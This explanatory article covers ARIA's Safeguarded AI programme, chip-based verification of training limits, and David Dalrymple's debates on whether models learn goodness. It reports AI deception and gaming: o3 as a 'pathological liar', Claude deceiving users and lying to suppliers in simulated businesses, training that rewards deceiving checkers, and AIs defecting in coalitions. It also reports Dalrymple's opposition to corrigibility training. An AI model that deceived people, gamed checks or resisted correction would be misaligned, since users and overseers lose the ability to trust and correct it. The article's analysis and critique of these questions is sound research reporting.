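The first worry is physical attack. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today. They reply that breaking a cap on training would mean tampering with thousands of chips without inspectors, informants or foreign spies noticing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose taking one in every thousand new devices apart. If a factory had sabotaged *m* devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

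*1 − 0.999ᵐ*

The chance of detecting tampering is only 1% for ten compromised devices, but 63% for a thousand and almost 100% for 20,000. Sampling therefore protects a training cap much better than it protects a secret model, which a thief could steal by breaking into a single device.

Governments would also have to deal with chips already sold. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, then a recall to fit some of them with the device. Older chips would matter less as total computing power grew. Nvidia's installed computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year in 2025, and at that rate the chips in use on a given date would supply at most 8% of the total three years later. But a census would miss smuggled chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading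 AI supercomputers.

Another objection is that whoever controls the updates would control much of the world's computing. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system could invite serious abuse. They would either require several major states to approve every rule or use the devices only for verification, which would give governments no new power to shut anything down. But under shared control, a state that discovered a flaw in the devices could refuse to sign the repair and then be the only one able to ignore the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might stop important states from accepting enforced rules.

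Finally, a country that makes its own chips can leave the agreement by producing them without the device. Aarne and Petrie answer that this would take time, and that monitoring factories would let other countries notice and react.

### China and the prospect of a slowdown

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. In late 2025, Reuters reported a Chinese effort to build such machines. Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution in July 2026 that this effort had ended the prospect of a general slowdown. He did not claim to know whether or when it would succeed, but he thought China's leaders had enough reason to expect success that a slowdown no longer looked worthwhile to them. He also thought AI had become less likely to turn against its makers, so each side now had more to fear from a rival secretly breaking a slowdown agreement than from its own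 systems.

A model that Petrie and colleagues describe helps to show the effect of these changes. In it, an agreement is stable if a country that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. Let the existing balance be worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe 0. With a chance of winning *p*, a risk of catastrophe *r* and a value of winning *W*, breaking the agreement is worth

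*p × (1 − r) × W = 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01*

That is almost the same as the value of keeping the agreement. If secure chip supplies raised *p* to 85% and safer AI lowered *r* to 2%, breaking it would be worth about 1.25.

A country that makes its own chips, as China is trying to do, could still fit the devices if it feared the race enough, so Dalrymple's case depends heavily on leaders believing that the risk is low. He conceded that a serious incident clearly different from misuse could still change their minds.

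He still thought the United States and China could cooperate against misuse. They could agree to stop publishing the weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy) of their most advanced models, and to offer access only to vetted organisations or through services that filter dangerous requests. Both could keep competing in military and commercial AI. Such an agreement would be easier to check than a limit on training, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model. FlexHEG could still help prevent theft by keeping each model encrypted except inside approved chips.

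## What happened to the programme and to Dalrymple's views

In November 2025, as the competition for the £18 million machine-learning grant was about to close, Dalrymple thought he would probably reject every applicant. He explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, showed the same trend. He expected commercial models to soon have many of the skills the grant was supposed to pay for, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping at once. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA cancelled the whole machine-learning area (the original TA2).

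ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools. Dalrymple's first idea for demonstrating them was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the tools, because a model can learn to pass tests by cheating, but a proof checker accepts only code that is correct in every case.

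ARIA had wanted the grant winner to keep its methods secret. ARIA now depends on models from companies it does not control, and its open-source tools may help improve those models at this same work.

### Could ordinary models do the work?

Later results support Dalrymple's forecast about proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues. Off-the-shelf models had to write a program for each specification and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that fills in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27% in Lean, where the models had to write more of the proof themselves.

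Anthropic has since reported a much harder feat in Lean, a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude produced largely on its own in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. For comparison, people needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the operating-system core in DARPA's helicopter. At that rate, verifying a million lines of code would take nearly 3,000 person-years.

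In both tests, however, people supplied the exact statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians had already published a proof that Claude could follow. The cancelled grant also covered physical systems, where deciding what to prove is much of the difficulty. The case for leaving the job to commercial models is therefore strong for software but weaker for power grids.

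### The turn to cybersecurity

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of physical-world applications from the original TA3. The applications were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through a general chat interface. ARIA decided that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Anyone who can use such a model directly can bypass the gatekeeper. ARIA let the first-round teams finish their projects and considered extending a few.

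Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it since before it began, took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann judged that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient to uncontained AI. She renumbered the remaining work, so that TA1 now means tools and TA2 means applications, starting with cybersecurity.

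ARIA's case for starting there is that someone who attacks a program over a network has to find an input that makes it do something its designers did not intend. A proof that no such input exists would prevent these attacks. But it would protect only against attacks on the code itself, not against phishing, badly configured systems or sabotage by a supplier. By the estimate ARIA uses, attacks on code account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of the damage.

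ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting the code in millions of Android devices. The work on containing agents is the closest of these to Dalrymple's original idea, although a container alone does not check what the AI produces.

In its call for proposals, ARIA gave the example of WireGuard, software that creates private networks over the internet. A control program sets which other devices each device may contact. Suppose an employee loses a laptop and an administrator cancels its access. The team would have to prove that no sequence of enrolments, key changes and cancellations lets the laptop reach a machine that the policy forbids it to contact. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the system for issuing identities is reliable. If that system gave a thief a valid identity, the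 thief would get in even though the proof still held.

An independent red team is meant to find gaps of this kind. The call set out eight-week cycles. Each project team spends six weeks building a system and proving it secure, while the red team can watch all of the work. The red team then has one week to break the system. In the last week, the project team studies the results and chooses a harder target. One week is short compared with the six that DARPA gave its hackers to attack the helicopter, but ARIA's red team has six weeks to prepare and may use AI.

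The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, which left time for at most eight cycles. ARIA expected each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, which is about half of a typical grant.

### What exists so far

ARIA lists 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. One of the active projects extends supermartingales, the kind of danger score used in the power-line example, to more complicated requirements about the order of events.

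In July 2026 Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that the programme would publish its theory of world modelling in September, in a document hundreds of pages long. The theory has to combine kinds of mathematics that are usually written about separately. A model of a power grid, for instance, needs differential equations for the flow of electricity and probability theory for equipment failures. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases.

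Programmers have also begun to write Kolm, a database that checks proofs. Dalrymple expects progress to come from "a million geniuses in a data center" rather than from one enormous intellect, and existing proof software was not designed for so many authors. Ammann's thesis describes how such a database should work. Each AI agent works on its own copy, so thousands can try different approaches without waiting for one another. The database accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof, and rechecks only what has changed. Kolm should also be able to import proofs from Lean. The code is public, but Dalrymple described it in July as very early.

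The start-up HASH has done some of the most practical work, on supply chains for medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chains, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA hopes the work will cut costs and deliver more drugs on time, but has not reported a guaranteed system in daily use.

Dalrymple said in July that outsiders had no world-modelling tool to try, and that he expected useful ones at the end of 2027. That roughly matches the original schedule, but the programme also ends then. Ammann has not yet settled who will maintain the tools afterwards.

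### Why Dalrymple became more hopeful

By then Dalrymple had also changed his mind about the danger. He told Cognitive Revolution that he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at less than 5%. According to an introduction to the episode, written by the Anthropic model Fable 5, his 2022 estimate was between 70% and 79%.

Since GPT-2, Dalrymple had questioned each new language model to see whether the models were becoming wise. For years he thought they were not, and he calls OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar". In 2025 he began to see progress in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Gemini helped him with questions about moral philosophy that he had given up on at Oxford. He thought Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps backwards, but that Fable 5 was on the right path again.

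Dalrymple believes some moral claims are objectively true, and he calls the ability to recognise them "wisdom". He points out that ancient Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians found the same quadratic equation because it was correct. In his view, cultures also converged on certain moral ideas because those ideas helped people cooperate, and cooperative groups did better. A model trained on human writing can pick up these ideas and make them more consistent.

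He also draws on *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others. If he is right, a model's bad alignment will also tend to show in its behaviour, as o3's did. Companies would then have a commercial reason to correct it, because customers do not want a model that lies to them.

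The experiment is good evidence that traits can spread from one kind of task to another. It is much weaker evidence that a model has discovered what is truly good, since the model could form the same scale by learning what people usually approve of. The milder claim that models learn a great deal about human values from human writing has wider support. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supporting versions of it.

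Dalrymple calls the new research direction "Alignment with Awakening". He wants developers to train models more on the world's wisdom traditions and to let a model judge its own answers by good principles. He would largely replace the common method of rewarding a model when its work passes an automatic check, because that method also rewards deceiving the checker. His proposal depends on the model already being a good judge. A model with a subtle fault might approve answers with the same fault, and training would then reinforce it.

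### Gabriel Alfour's objections

In January 2026, Gabriel Alfour, who wants AI development to slow down, challenged these ideas in a dialogue with Dalrymple on the forum LessWrong, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because of how the world is. Dalrymple's example is the integral in calculus, which he would expect aliens to discover too. He argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models had learned goodness as a concept of this kind.

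Alfour replied that if goodness were like calculus, people would have a standard definition of it and reliable methods for whole classes of moral problems. But they still disagree about abortion and prisons, and do not know how best to raise children. Models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone phrases the question. He thinks a model can learn what people believe about goodness more easily than what goodness is.

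Dalrymple answered that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would be gone by 2032. Alfour thought it irresponsible to stake humanity's future on a prediction so far removed from anything people can check today.

They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Dalrymple said that benchmarks are a poor measure of a model's goodness, but that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour objected that anyone who spends that long with a system changes in response to it and gradually comes to share its assumptions. He would trust someone more who had placed models in many realistic moral situations and recorded how they behaved.

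Dalrymple accepted part of this criticism. His belief in objective goodness had returned because he had talked to language models about it, and he knew that this should make some people very suspicious. If his own judgement had been his only concern, he said, "I would have stayed away from LLMs." According to the notes to the July interview, he said his evidence is so informal that "I can't even transfer the evidence". He asks people to talk to the models and judge for themselves. But a wise model and one that is very good at sounding wise could give the same answers, so repeating his experiment would not settle the question.

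### How the models behave

The models' behaviour is easier to check, and some of it is evidence against his view. Alfour complained that Claude Opus was very deceptive in chats and coding. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users, and said in the comments that he still came across subtle deceptions every day. He blamed training that rewards passing tests, and system prompts full of threats and prohibitions. He compared the models to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam.

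Nathan Labenz raised another case in the July interview. When the company Andon Labs had models run simulated businesses, Claude lied to suppliers and tried to corner markets, while OpenAI's GPT played fairly. Dalrymple suspects that Anthropic caused this by telling Claude during some of its training that it was in a test and should try to break the rules. Claude may have learned that any behaviour is acceptable in a simulation. He said he could not prove this. If he is right, Claude's good behaviour depends on whether it thinks a situation is real, and Dalrymple says no AI can be very confident about that.

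These examples suggest that understanding what is good is not enough, though they do not refute the claim that models understand it. As one commenter on the dialogue pointed out, a model may know what good means and not care. Dalrymple does not trust current models with critical systems unless they use formal verification.

### Proofs for a coalition of AIs

Dalrymple now expects both well-aligned and rogue AIs to exist, and he wants the well-aligned ones to form a coalition for defence. Proofs would let them cooperate more closely. If one AI writes an operating system and proves that it has no backdoor, another can use the system without trusting its author. But the proof cannot show that the author has good intentions, so the coalition would still need another way to decide which AIs to admit.

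Labenz worried that AIs might soon do months of work on a single instruction, with perhaps one chance in a thousand of deliberately working against the user. Dalrymple agreed that this was plausible, but said that a group would contain the danger. He imagined 20 AIs working together, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on any given day. If they defect independently, the chance that a majority does so on the same day is

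*Σ C(20, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 11 to 20 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸*

This is effectively zero. But copies of one model may share a fault. If the same trigger makes all 20 defect together, the daily chance is one in a thousand, and the chance over a year is

*1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%*

Dalrymple's answer is to have between 5 and 31 centres of power, with different system prompts and preferably different underlying models. He thinks different prompts alone are probably enough, though they would not remove a fault that all the copies had learned in training. Even if the members were independent, one in a group of 20 would defect about every 50 days, so the group would also have to stop any single member from doing serious damage.

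He says he does not know how the coalition would start. His best guess is a more structured version of Moltbook, a platform where AI agents could meet. Moltbook spread quickly, but many people removed their agents when they gained nothing from it. A coalition that earned money by writing business software might keep its members and spend part of their time on public goods, such as secure operating systems. He thinks the coalition is probably a year or two away, and expects cyberattacks to do much more damage in the meantime.

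Ammann does not assume that the models will be trustworthy. In her thesis, she lists as an open question whether they will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", and acknowledges that how much AI can help with proofs depends partly on how well aligned it is. According to the interview's notes, Dalrymple, by contrast, opposes training models to be corrigible (willing to let people correct them or shut them down), because he thinks it teaches them that they have no say in what happens to them. If he is wrong about the models' wisdom, leaving out this training would remove a safeguard when people needed it.

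### What the 5% leaves out

The notes list five ways in which Dalrymple thinks a catastrophe could still happen:

- He is wrong that advanced AI tends to become wise.
- Solar farms that power AI compete with people for the land that grows food.
- Someone uses AI to cause a biological disaster.
- A country launches a first strike with an unproven superweapon.
- Two powerful and violent coalitions of AIs go to war.

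His estimate leaves out some outcomes that other people would call disasters. He separately gives a 20–30% chance of a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power. He also considers it certain that biological humans will gradually lose control of the future to their successors, and thinks this need not be bad. Someone who accepted his forecasts but considered that loss of control a catastrophe would put the risk close to 100%.
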